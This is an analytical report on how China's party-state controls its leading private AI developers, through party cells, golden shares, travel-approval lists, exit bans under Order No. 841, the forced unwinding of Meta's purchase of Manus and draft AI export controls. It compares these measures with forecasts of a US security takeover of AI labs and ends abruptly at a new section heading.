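# How China's party-state is tightening control over its leading AI developers, and what that shows about forecasts of a security takeover in the United States

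## The Chinese state's hold on private AI firms before 2025

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent train China's most capable general-purpose AI models. None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise, but since 2025 the Chinese party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) has tightened its control over what these companies and their staff may do. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that some leading AI staff at private firms now need permission to travel abroad. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

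Some forecasters expect American security agencies to take charge of advanced AI, and China is the closest example so far, which is partly why people outside China are watching it. Most of the tools Chinese officials are using are older than the AI companies, so it is hard to judge how much has changed without knowing what controls already existed.

### The companies and the agencies

The table shows the seven developers as of October 2026. A model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training. Once a developer releases them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

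| Developer | Founder or parent | Ownership | Main models | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, also founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private; first outside investors in June 2026 | DeepSeek | Yes |
| Alibaba | Jack Ma and co-founders | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen | Many, though not every top model |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Private; preparing a Hong Kong listing | Kimi | Yes |
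| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Researchers from Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong; state funds among its investors | GLM | Mostly |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax | Mostly, for recent text models |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming | Private; a state-linked fund took 1% of its main Chinese unit | Doubao | Mostly not |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng and co-founders | Listed in Hong Kong | Hunyuan | Some |

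China's private AI firms vary widely in their ties to the state. DeepSeek's first outside funding round gave voting rights to a state fund and none to commercial investors, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026). Moonshot's founder is a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Meta and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO*. The company had to unwind an overseas holding structure as it prepared to list, which Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links to new demands from Chinese regulators. Zhipu and MiniMax began trading within a day of each other in January 2026 (Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public*, 2026), but they differ greatly in how close they are to the state.

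ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a close reading of the two companies' prospectuses, calls Zhipu a favourite of state funds and finds that MiniMax sought government money much less. Zhipu also has many state customers. In the first nine months of 2025, telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, supplied 13.6% of its revenue from software installed on clients' own machines, and other public-sector clients supplied a further 29.4%. The prospectus does not include the public sector's share of total revenue, but having these customers gives Zhipu reasons to keep officials happy even where no regulation requires it.

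Six official bodies hold most of the power over these firms. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services and the data behind them. The Commerce Ministry controls exports and keeps a list of technologies that companies may not transfer abroad, or may transfer only under licence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial policy for telecoms, software and hardware.

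The National Development and Reform Commission writes China's economic plans and reviews inbound and outbound investment. Its 2017 measures on overseas investment by companies (*企业境外投资管理办法*) require Chinese firms to get approval for investments abroad or file a record of them, and forbid investments that threaten national security. The measures define investment broadly, including setting up a foreign subsidiary and even controlling a foreign firm through a contract or trust. Companies make their own investment decisions and bear the risk.

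The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. Some of its power over companies comes from the Law on Guarding State Secrets. NPC Observer (2024), a site that tracks China's legislature, compares the law's 2010 and 2024 texts. Under Article 34 of the 2024 text, network operators (a category broad enough to include any company with an online service) must help state-security organs and the police investigate leaks. They must also stop and report any leak they find, and delete material on request.

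The People's Liberation Army, the party's armed forces, deals with AI firms mainly as a buyer. Article 41 of the secrets law requires any company to pass a review and obtain a secrecy qualification before doing weapons research or production, but it does not oblige any firm to take on such work.

### Older means of influence

Party organisations inside companies are the most widespread of these. The 1993 Company Law required every company in China, foreign or domestic, to allow them, and Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, describes how they have since multiplied and taken on a role in personnel and management. In 2018 the securities regulator made them compulsory in domestically listed firms, according to CNAS (2019), an American think tank. The rule does not apply to companies listed only in Hong Kong or New York, but it would presumably apply to DeepSeek, which is aiming to list in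 Shanghai.

Private companies had 1.6 million party cells in 2023, according to official figures reported by China Observers, and Alibaba alone had 200 cells with more than 7,000 members by 2018. It is much less clear what the cells decide. CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance* cites an April 2018 article, on a website run by the party's personnel department, that praised Tencent for how far its party organisation and its management overlapped. But a commentator in South China Morning Post's *Why PR chiefs are running Communist Party branches at China tech firms* said a private firm's committee usually matters little in running the business, which is why companies put the head of public relations or personnel in charge of it. Both accounts can be right, because a committee of senior managers gives the party a direct channel into the company's decisions, while one chaired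 by the PR director is closer to a liaison office. The cell counts don't show how many companies have each kind.

Between 2020 and 2022 officials used blunter methods on the big internet companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had publicly criticised China's financial regulators shortly before. Didi, China's main ride-hailing company, listed in New York in June 2021, and within days the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and barred it from taking new customers. The regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan the following year.

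As that campaign wound down, the state turned to buying small stakes in companies, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. A golden share is a state holding, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The idea came from the media business. According to Sayari (2026), which sells corporate-ownership data, it was originally meant to let media companies grow with private and foreign capital while the government kept some control. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, The Irish Times (2023) reported.

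On 4 January 2023, a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level official at the Cyberspace Administration. Unnamed people told a newspaper that the purpose was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. According to AsiaFundManagers, the fund's other backers included the state companies CITIC, China Post and China Mobile, and there was a similar 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese unit. According to a GW Law student brief, Tencent is also subject to such a stake, and these shares give the state control "or at least the option of it".

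That option mostly concerned what people could watch and read. Alibaba's golden shares were in its media units, not in the cloud division that builds Qwen. ByteDance is the more serious case because the state's stake was in its main domestic company. Even so, a director with a say over content has less control than one who chooses which model to train next. The Irish Times also noted that in many of the deals, outsiders did not know which rights the government had obtained.

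Window guidance, meaning informal instructions from officials to firms, leaves even less of a trace because officials usually do not publish it. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, gives the current example of officials encouraging state-linked cloud companies and data centres to move away from the American chipmaker Nvidia, alongside purchasing mandates and tax breaks for domestic chips. She argues that the state shapes AI mostly through what it supplies. It plans the power stations, data centres and university places, then leaves companies to compete, in line with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Firms that depend on the state for these resources will tend to listen to officials' suggestions.

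### Who already needed permission to travel

China abolished exit visas for its citizens years ago, but some people have always needed permission to leave. Prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms have faced travel restrictions for years, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, and state firms are known to hold their senior executives' passports. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes the same practice in government, where employees hand in their passports for "safekeeping" and need official approval to get them back. This was long common for high-level officials and has since spread to lower-level staff, including those in schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities cite corruption and leaks of state secrets as the reasons.

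China's state-secrets law requires people in classified posts to get approval before going abroad, and officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to the national interest. This rule was Article 37 of the law in 2010 and is now Article 45. People who leave classified posts also go through a cooling-off period with limits on new jobs and foreign travel.

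Employers also restrict foreign travel. Some public servants and state-firm employees cannot apply for a passport without a statement from their employer (Song, 2022, *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*). Under its rules, a state surveying and mapping institute registered three main groups with the border police: officials from division level up, heads of companies the institute controlled, and staff in classified posts (中国测绘科学研究院, 2019). People on the register could normally make one private trip abroad a year, and those who handled the most sensitive secrets could normally make none. 浙江财经大学, a provincial university of finance and economics, keeps the passports of academics from associate professor up, even though they are unlikely to handle highly sensitive secrets.

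An exit ban is a separate measure, a formal order that stops a person from leaving China. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets central government departments impose one on anyone they decide "may endanger national security or interests" (English text on eGuizhou, a government site, 2019). Bans are also common in civil matters. According to Song, courts placed 34,000 on debtors in the three years before March 2019.

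Engineers at private AI companies mostly did not need official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg's sources said some had to report their foreign trips but did not necessarily need consent. The newer measures extend an old rule for state personnel to people who never worked for the state. Officials reportedly choose these people more for their importance to the country than for their rank or employer.

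### What would count as a takeover

In this report, a takeover has happened when a state or security body decides what a developer researches, who works there and who may use its models. This definition is more useful than the looser one people often use, which covers anything from a new licence requirement to nationalisation.

State control over a firm's work comes in four degrees, from weakest to strongest. Under restriction, the state forbids an act, as when the Cyberspace Administration stopped Didi from signing up customers. Under approval, an act needs the state's consent first, as when someone who does classified work wants to go abroad. Under direction, officials tell the firm what to do, and guidance to data centres to drop Nvidia chips is a mild form of this. Under command, the state runs the work itself, as governments run nuclear weapons laboratories.

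Nothing on the public record before 2025 shows that any of the seven developers was close to a takeover. Officials could stop, question and pressure the companies, but the companies still chose their own projects. Restrictions alone do not amount to a takeover, however many there are, because a takeover requires direction or command over all of a developer's research, staff and users. Approval can be hard to distinguish from direction, since an official who withholds consent until a company changes its plans is effectively giving orders.

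Forecasters, usually with the United States in mind, predict that this sort of arrangement cannot last. They expect governments to stop treating AI systems as commercial products as the systems become good enough at hacking, weapons design or AI research to shift the balance of power between countries. National-security agencies would then take charge, either by nationalising the developers or by leaving them in private hands while officials vet the staff, guard the model weights, set the research agenda and decide who gets access. Some forecasters welcome this prospect and others dread it, but they agree that growing capability would cause it.

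### How good the evidence is

Claims about Chinese control rest on sources of very uneven quality, of which published law is the most reliable. Anyone can read Article 45 of the secrets law and confirm the power it gives officials, but the text doesn't show how often they use it or against whom.

Much of the recent news comes from unnamed people who spoke to a single outlet. The main example is Bloomberg's travel story of May 2026. Fortune (2026) repeated it, and InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relayed a follow-up in September about the families of AI staff, but the evidence is still only what Bloomberg's sources told it. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment on the May story. Such reports can also be right about the direction of policy but wrong about its extent. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing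 overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, described talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. China proposed new export controls in October, but AsiaOne reported that they left out access to models through online interfaces, which is how many foreign customers use them.

Some of the most serious claims, especially those about military use and firms' forced cooperation with the state, come from American government bodies. The US government has a stake in these claims because it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and has to justify doing so. Its agencies may also have intelligence that nobody else has, so it is sensible to seek corroboration, such as procurement records or company documents. The same caution applies to Chinese state media. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com,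 2026), the news that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad came from a social-media account with ties to the state broadcaster. The account published it days after the export proposal had alarmed foreign users.

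## Travel approval and exit bans for AI researchers

Chinese officials have two ways of keeping an AI researcher in the country. They have an unpublished list of people at private firms who need permission to go abroad, and they can impose a formal exit ban under published law. In September 2026, breaking the rules on technology exports became a new ground for such a ban. Officials put people on the list because of how important they are, whereas the new ground for a ban depends on something a person has done. News stories often treat the two measures as one, since both are meant to stop technology leaking abroad.

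### From advice to an approval list

On 1 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. DeepSeek had become famous a few weeks earlier when it released its R1 model. Officials feared that travellers would leak sensitive information and that American companies would acquire valuable technology, according to a summary by The Decoder, an AI news site. The authorities did not forbid the trips, and their advice covered only the United States.

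Later that month The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of important employees, especially those in research and development. According to NDTV's account of the report, this was to stop them from leaving China without approval. Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first blames the Chinese government, then a few lines later names High-Flyer. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the restrictions came from DeepSeek's managers or from the government, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees they affected. DeepSeek had its own reasons to hold on to its engineers once its rivals had heard of them, so the passport story is weak evidence of a state order.

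The state's role is much clearer in Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026, carried by The Straits Times, that government agencies had begun telling founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed official approval to travel overseas. The 2025 advice had left that decision to the traveller. Bloomberg's sources did not think the policy was necessarily connected with the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company whose co-founders reportedly could not leave China while officials investigated its sale to Meta.

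By 28 September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to a second Bloomberg report, carried by Business Standard as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already notified several people, and officials reportedly plan to add more names. It is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of everyone on the list.

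Most of these relatives presumably know nothing about training AI models, so the limits are more likely meant to discourage executives from staying abroad, where their families could not join them, than to prevent leaks. The older travel limits on scientists and state executives have also long affected their families. In June 2026 the government published a human rights plan that promised to "prevent and rectify" unlawful limits on the movement of relatives of people involved in crimes, according to Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders*. The promise does not cover an AI executive's family, because nobody has accused the executive of anything.

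### How the approval list is said to work

Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country and not just by rank or employer, so it is harder to predict who will be on the list than who is covered by the older rules for state personnel. A young engineer who designed a crucial part of a training method could need permission to travel even if her head of department does not.

Approval is also stricter than the duty to report foreign trips, which some private-sector engineers already had. Someone who only has to report a trip can go unless the authorities object, but someone who needs approval has to wait for an answer, so officials can stop a trip by not replying. No published rule requires them to give a reason.

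It is less certain who holds the passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported in May 2026 that top engineers and researchers had to surrender theirs to their employers. The formal reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes presented the requirement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance, and The Next Web found the distinction blurred in practice. If the account is right, companies do much of the enforcement, because holding employees' passports stops them from travelling abroad before border officials are involved.

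Accounts from state workplaces give some idea of how travel approval works. A retired civil servant in Anhui province told the BBC that his workplace had collected passports since about 2018, according to Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*. Employees had to explain why they wanted to travel, and managers were more likely to approve a visit to relatives than a holiday. His former employer still has his passport a year after he retired. A man at a state-owned financial institution in Beijing said that managers there had ruled out "sensitive countries such as Japan" by word of mouth. Nobody has reported whether AI companies have similar practices, but outsiders would find an unwritten rule there just as hard to detect.

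Bloomberg's sources could not say how many people the list would affect, how senior they would be or which roles officials might add. There are no public figures for requests or refusals. It is also not known which agency makes the final decision, how long it takes, or whether a person can appeal.

The legal basis is also unclear. Officials could bring AI engineers under the state-secrets law's travel rules by formally classifying their jobs, but there is no report that they have done so, and the law would not obviously cover someone who knows only commercial secrets. The new exit rules do not provide a clear basis either. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the large Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that these rules create no new system of exit approval. The list may rest only on instructions to companies and the knowledge that refusing to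 cooperate would be unwise.

The list is a clear case of approval on the scale of control from restriction to command. Officials decide whether a researcher may go abroad, but there are no reports that they decide what she works on or whether DeepSeek may hire her. They also gain some leverage over founders, who may need to travel to meet customers and investors and so have another reason to stay on good terms with the government. There is no public evidence so far that officials have used travel approval to change a company's research.

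### Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841, a new regulation on leaving and entering China, in July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Much of it concerns visas, travel safety and agencies that help people with immigration paperwork, but four of its first seven articles are relevant to people who work with technology. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives those seven articles in Chinese and English.

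Article 2, on travel warnings, requires border officials to try, when necessary, to dissuade citizens from visiting the most dangerous countries. The dangers it lists include war, crime, natural disasters and disease, so it would be an awkward basis for advising AI researchers to avoid the United States.

Article 3 is more useful to an official who suspects that someone is taking technology abroad. Travellers must have true and lawful reasons for their trips, and immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. Anyone who issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. If a traveller lies or submits false papers, officers may stop the trip. They could therefore stop an engineer who claims to be going on holiday but is going to a job interview, even if the engineer has not broken any export rule.

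Article 4 contains three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen.

| What the person has done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Received administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Committed illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or another body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
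| Broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or other State Council departments | No limit stated |

The technology ground applies only if a person has broken rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters (违反出口管制、技术进出口管理等规定) and there is a possible danger to national industrial or technological security (可能危害国家产业安全、技术安全). An engineer who knows something valuable but has not broken these rules does not qualify. Song and Guan state that officials may not use this provision against someone solely because of their job or employer.

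Many accounts left out the first condition, though every ground in Article 4, as worded, requires illegal conduct of some kind. Capital FM's reprint of the BBC story said the rules apply to anyone considered a threat to industrial or technological security. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, made a similar mistake in a note for companies. It read Article 4 as allowing a ban whenever someone might endanger national security, whether or not that person had broken an export rule.

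Even so, the first condition offers less protection than it appears to. The character 等, roughly "and the like", leaves the list of rules open. People can be banned from leaving for border offences only after they have received a penalty, but Article 4 has no such requirement for technology cases. The Commerce Ministry can therefore decide both that someone broke the rules and that she must stay in China. It needs to find only a possible danger, and it can impose a ban with no end date. An analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, published in the National Law Review, found no official guidance on when a violation would count as endangering technological security.

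Under Article 6, the deciding body must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and of how to seek redress. It may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. This exception could cover a large share of technology cases, because officials can impose the ban only if they believe a person may endanger technological security. Chinese citizens have no way to look up their own status. According to the BBC, people who receive no notice usually learn of a ban when they apply for travel documents or try to leave the country.

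The state also has a wider power over travel than the technology ground: Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets it stop people from leaving on national-security grounds even if they have violated nothing. Press accounts of a power to keep people in the country because of what they know were wrong about Order No. 841, but not far wrong about Chinese law as a whole. The order adds a ground specific to technology and puts the Commerce Ministry in charge of it. It also gives travellers a right to written reasons, which Song and Guan treat as an addition to the 2013 law, although officials can withhold those reasons when they matter most.

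### One invitation under each system

Suppose that a researcher at DeepSeek receives an invitation to present a paper at a machine-learning conference abroad.

If she is on the approval list, an official or her employer has presumably told her already. She asks for permission and waits. If the answer is no, she has no published standard to challenge it with, and if DeepSeek is keeping her passport, she cannot go. The September extension probably doesn't affect her husband and children, since Bloomberg's sources said it applies to the families of certain executives.

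Suppose she has her passport at home and decides to go without permission. Song and Guan discuss this situation for public officials, whose employers often hold their travel documents. In their view, failing to get the employer's approval is generally an internal matter. Border officers can stop a person only if a competent authority has imposed a formal ban and notified them. By the same reasoning, the researcher could board her flight, although she might lose her job or face a ban when she returned. But officials who learned of her plans in time could turn their refusal into a formal ban under Article 12.

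If she is not on the list, the question is whether she has done anything that Order No. 841 covers. Her reason for travelling is true and her invitation is genuine, so Article 3 is not a problem. Her position under Article 4 depends on whether she has broken a rule on technology exports.

Presenting a paper does not appear to violate China's regulations on technology imports and exports, which define an export as moving technology out of the country through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Examples include transferring or licensing a patent, handing over know-how and providing technical services. A talk about results DeepSeek has already published is hard to fit into any of these.

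She could get into trouble over a conversation afterwards. Most entries in the Commerce Ministry's technology export catalogue, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) translates, are restricted rather than banned. The ministry's rules forbid substantive negotiations with foreign parties over restricted technologies until the exporter has a preliminary licence document. If one of DeepSeek's training methods were on the restricted list, she could break the rules by discussing licensing terms with a foreign company, even if she handed over no files. The outbound investment rules in force since July 2026 reportedly also forbid moving prohibited technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance.

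She might even have broken the law before travelling. The Export Control Law (2020) covers technical data, and it applies when a Chinese citizen supplies a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation. If she had emailed controlled data to a foreign co-author, officials could cite that email as a violation and ban her from making the trip.

But if they only fear what she might reveal at the conference, Article 4 does not apply, because she has not yet broken any rule. Officials still seem to have had such cases in mind. In their published explanation of the order (machine translation on Webull), they complained of people who leave China and then illegally transfer technology. To stop someone before a first offence, they would have to use Article 12, catch her in a false statement, or put her on the approval list. The list is by far the easiest, because it requires neither evidence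 of an offence nor a formal decision.

### The critics and the official reply

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the order violates the right to leave one's country. Under international human rights law, a state may limit this right only if the limit is necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve a legitimate aim. Human Rights Watch argues that undefined terms such as "national security interests" fail this test and that withholding notice denies people due process. It accepts that many of the provisions consolidate older law. However, it misreads Article 5 as letting officials stop blacklisted foreigners from leaving, when the article provides for refusing them travel documents or entry.

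Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a narrower point about procedure in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). He expects people could easily face a ban without even the basic protections in the text, because officials define national security so broadly. This is the most serious legal objection, since a person would need written reasons to argue that she had not broken any export rule.

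Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was more cautious. He said that the rules give officials a "wide remit" and that their terms are vague and easy to adjust, but that outsiders would learn how officials use the remit only once there were cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Hamamoto (2026), who works for a Japanese company that sells export-control software, looked for cases after the order took effect and found none, according to his *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*. He found no detailed implementing rules either.

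The National Immigration Administration replied to the criticism on the day the order came into force. It said the order places no additional controls on ordinary citizens and will not affect tourism, family visits, study or business, according to *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) in Global Times, a party-run newspaper. The newspaper also quoted an unnamed professor at China People's Police University, who explained the two conditions in Article 4 and accused Western media of ignoring them. He objected to Reuters' reference to a bar on citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security".

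The professor is right about the text, and Reuters' wording was misleading. But the reply does little to reassure AI researchers, because its assurance is about ordinary citizens and the government has reportedly singled out these researchers as unusually important. The administration's published statement did not address the approval list or explain who would check a finding that someone had broken an export rule.

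Global Times pointed out that other governments restrict travel too. The US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are causing, or are likely to cause, serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Australia can refuse or cancel a passport if it reasonably suspects that the person would do something prejudicial to security. The comparison is fair for Article 12 but less convincing for the technology ground. Hamamoto notes that American and Japanese export controls apply when someone hands technology to a foreigner, and do not stop a person who knows about the technology from leaving. He calls the Chinese approach unique for now, at least among the three countries he compares.

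Chinese authorities have also long stopped people at the border for other reasons. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders told the BBC that records mentioning exit bans in the supreme court's database rose from 89 in 2016 to 188,760 in 2025. The share of civil verdicts that dealt with such bans rose from about 0.23% in 2019 to 7.3% in 2025. These figures suggest that the Commerce Ministry would have no practical difficulty in enforcing a ban, but they come from the courts, so they can't be used to estimate how many engineers the ministry will stop.

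### What the restrictions have cost

Bloomberg's May report warned that the approval list could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. It also said that engineers who want international careers face a choice between staying in China and leaving earlier than they had planned. Since officials choose people for their importance, a talented graduate has good reason to go abroad before they notice her. Chinese researchers already working overseas risk losing the freedom to leave again if they go home to join DeepSeek.

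These predictions are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that any has come true. Bloomberg's September report predicted a further "chilling effect" on the industry but gave no examples of people who had left or turned down a job. There don't seem to be public figures on withdrawn conference talks, failed recruitment or earlier emigration that isolate the effect of the travel rules.

The most visible burdens so far are administrative. Song and Guan advise technology companies to include foreign travel in their export-control procedures, with written records and clear limits on what each employee may discuss. They also recommend an extra review before an employee joins an overseas competitor, takes a long-term post abroad or starts joint research. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers tell multinational companies to reconsider how they plan staff transfers and research partnerships. According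 to Hamamoto, the Japanese news agency Kyodo found companies wary just before the order, partly because nobody knew how officials would apply it.

That uncertainty may discourage travel even if officials never issue a technology ban. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" about leaks in sensitive fields. A researcher may turn down an invitation without ever asking for permission, and a count of refusals would not include her decision. Conference attendance would be a better measure, though still difficult to interpret, since Chinese researchers also miss conferences because they cannot get visas.

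## Controls on foreign buyers, foreign money and model exports

Even if researchers stay in China, their work can go abroad when a foreign company buys their start-up or when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. Chinese officials moved to control both in 2026. In April they ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in October they proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the country's largest models.

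### The sale of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using other software. The company started in China and later moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy it for about $2 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Commerce Ministry first reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, and the National Development and Reform Commission then led a security review. In April 2026 the commission ordered Meta to unwind the deal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials reportedly kept Manus's co-founders in China before Order No. 841 took effect, so any formal exit ban would have needed an older legal basis, probably Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law.

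Press accounts do not name the legal provision behind the order to Meta. The commission's role suggests that it was the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. The measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and require a review when a foreign buyer would gain control of a business in fields such as important information technology. If officials prohibit a completed deal, the buyer must sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

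Even so, Meta was an American company buying a Singaporean one, and it isn't obvious why Beijing had a say. The word "indirectly" may explain it, because whoever buys a Singapore parent company also gets any Chinese subsidiaries, staff and code it still controls, although it is unclear how much Manus still had in China by then. Export law may also explain it. Reuters' sources said officials had opened investigations into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws. If engineers wrote the software in China, moving it to Singapore may have been an export that needed permission, even before Meta made an offer. There does not seem to be a public finding on this.

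The founders' presence in China may have mattered more than either argument. China blocks Meta's social networks, so officials could not threaten to shut them down, but they could pressure the people who ran Manus.

Manus survived the break-up. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), a weekly digest that credits CNBC and Reuters, reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in early October 2026, in its first funding round since the split, and is reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. There are no reports that officials took over its management or chose its products. They used restriction, the weakest of the four degrees of control, but applied it to the ownership of a company that had already left the country. Founders can no longer count on being able to move to Singapore and then sell to an American buyer.

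### American investors and Chinese money abroad

The Manus order is weak evidence of how China treats ordinary investment, because a foreign fund that buys 5% of a start-up does not control it. But at meetings with technology companies in early summer 2026, Chinese officials also raised possible new restrictions on who may fund domestic AI start-ups, according to one of Reuters' sources. The Financial Times also reported that regulators were asking how to stop the West from acquiring leading start-ups, according to Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026).

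No published Chinese rule appears to bar Americans from investing in AI developers as a group, but officials can get some of the same effect by restricting how the companies are structured. Foreign funds have usually invested in Chinese technology firms by buying shares in an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, that controls the Chinese business. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas structure before listing. Foreigners who invest directly in the Chinese company must use channels that Chinese regulators supervise much more closely.

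The US government also restricts American investors. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred them from funding Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), with some exceptions, including one for publicly traded shares. The largest Chinese models took about twice that much computing to train, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk. Washington had therefore already blocked much of this investment, so new Chinese limits would matter most to investors from other countries and to Americans backing smaller start-ups.

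The other set of rules concerns Chinese companies that invest abroad. The authorities issued them in early June 2026, and they took effect on 1 July. Reuters called them sweeping and said they tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data and national security. They go beyond the approval and filing duties of the 2017 measures. Notably, one clause reportedly bans moving prohibited technology abroad through technical staff or guidance.

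Without the staff clause, a developer could easily get around the export controls by sending employees abroad. Suppose a Chinese developer sets up a subsidiary in Singapore and posts ten engineers there, who rebuild the company's training system from memory. They have carried no files across the border and signed no licence, but under the staff clause the posting itself can be a violation.

That only works if the engineers' knowledge is on a list of controlled technologies. Beijing added some AI algorithms to the Commerce Ministry's technology export catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US business. The catalogue still did not list large models when the outbound rules came into force, so the clause probably had little effect on a company like DeepSeek at that point. The ministry was already working on a longer list.

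### From closed meetings to a draft list

The Commerce Ministry led the summer meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which officials from the National Development and Reform Commission also attended. According to Reuters' sources, participants discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. One source said officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two said the scope was still undecided and the limits might apply only to future models. The Financial Times reported that the ministry had also asked companies about restricting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data abroad.

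Reuters also found a proposal in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court that may indicate what officials will do. At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed three tiers of control for open-source AI: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and a ban on public release, or a limit to domestic use, for the most sensitive frontier models.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their proposal as Announcement No. 48 of 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

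The proposed bans mostly concern attacks on the Chinese state and the protection of its secrets. They cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code, agents built for defence or core government systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", its most sensitive category. Exporting a very large or capable general-purpose model would require a licence, but would not be banned because of the model's size or ranking alone. The draft is milder in that respect than the legal experts' top tier.

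A strange mixture of technologies would need a licence. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists AI-assisted searches for software flaws, agents that plan tasks and use tools, voiceprint recognition, translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages, and techniques for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Bloomberg's *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), published in The Straits Times, adds the design of AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes.

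### Which models would need a licence

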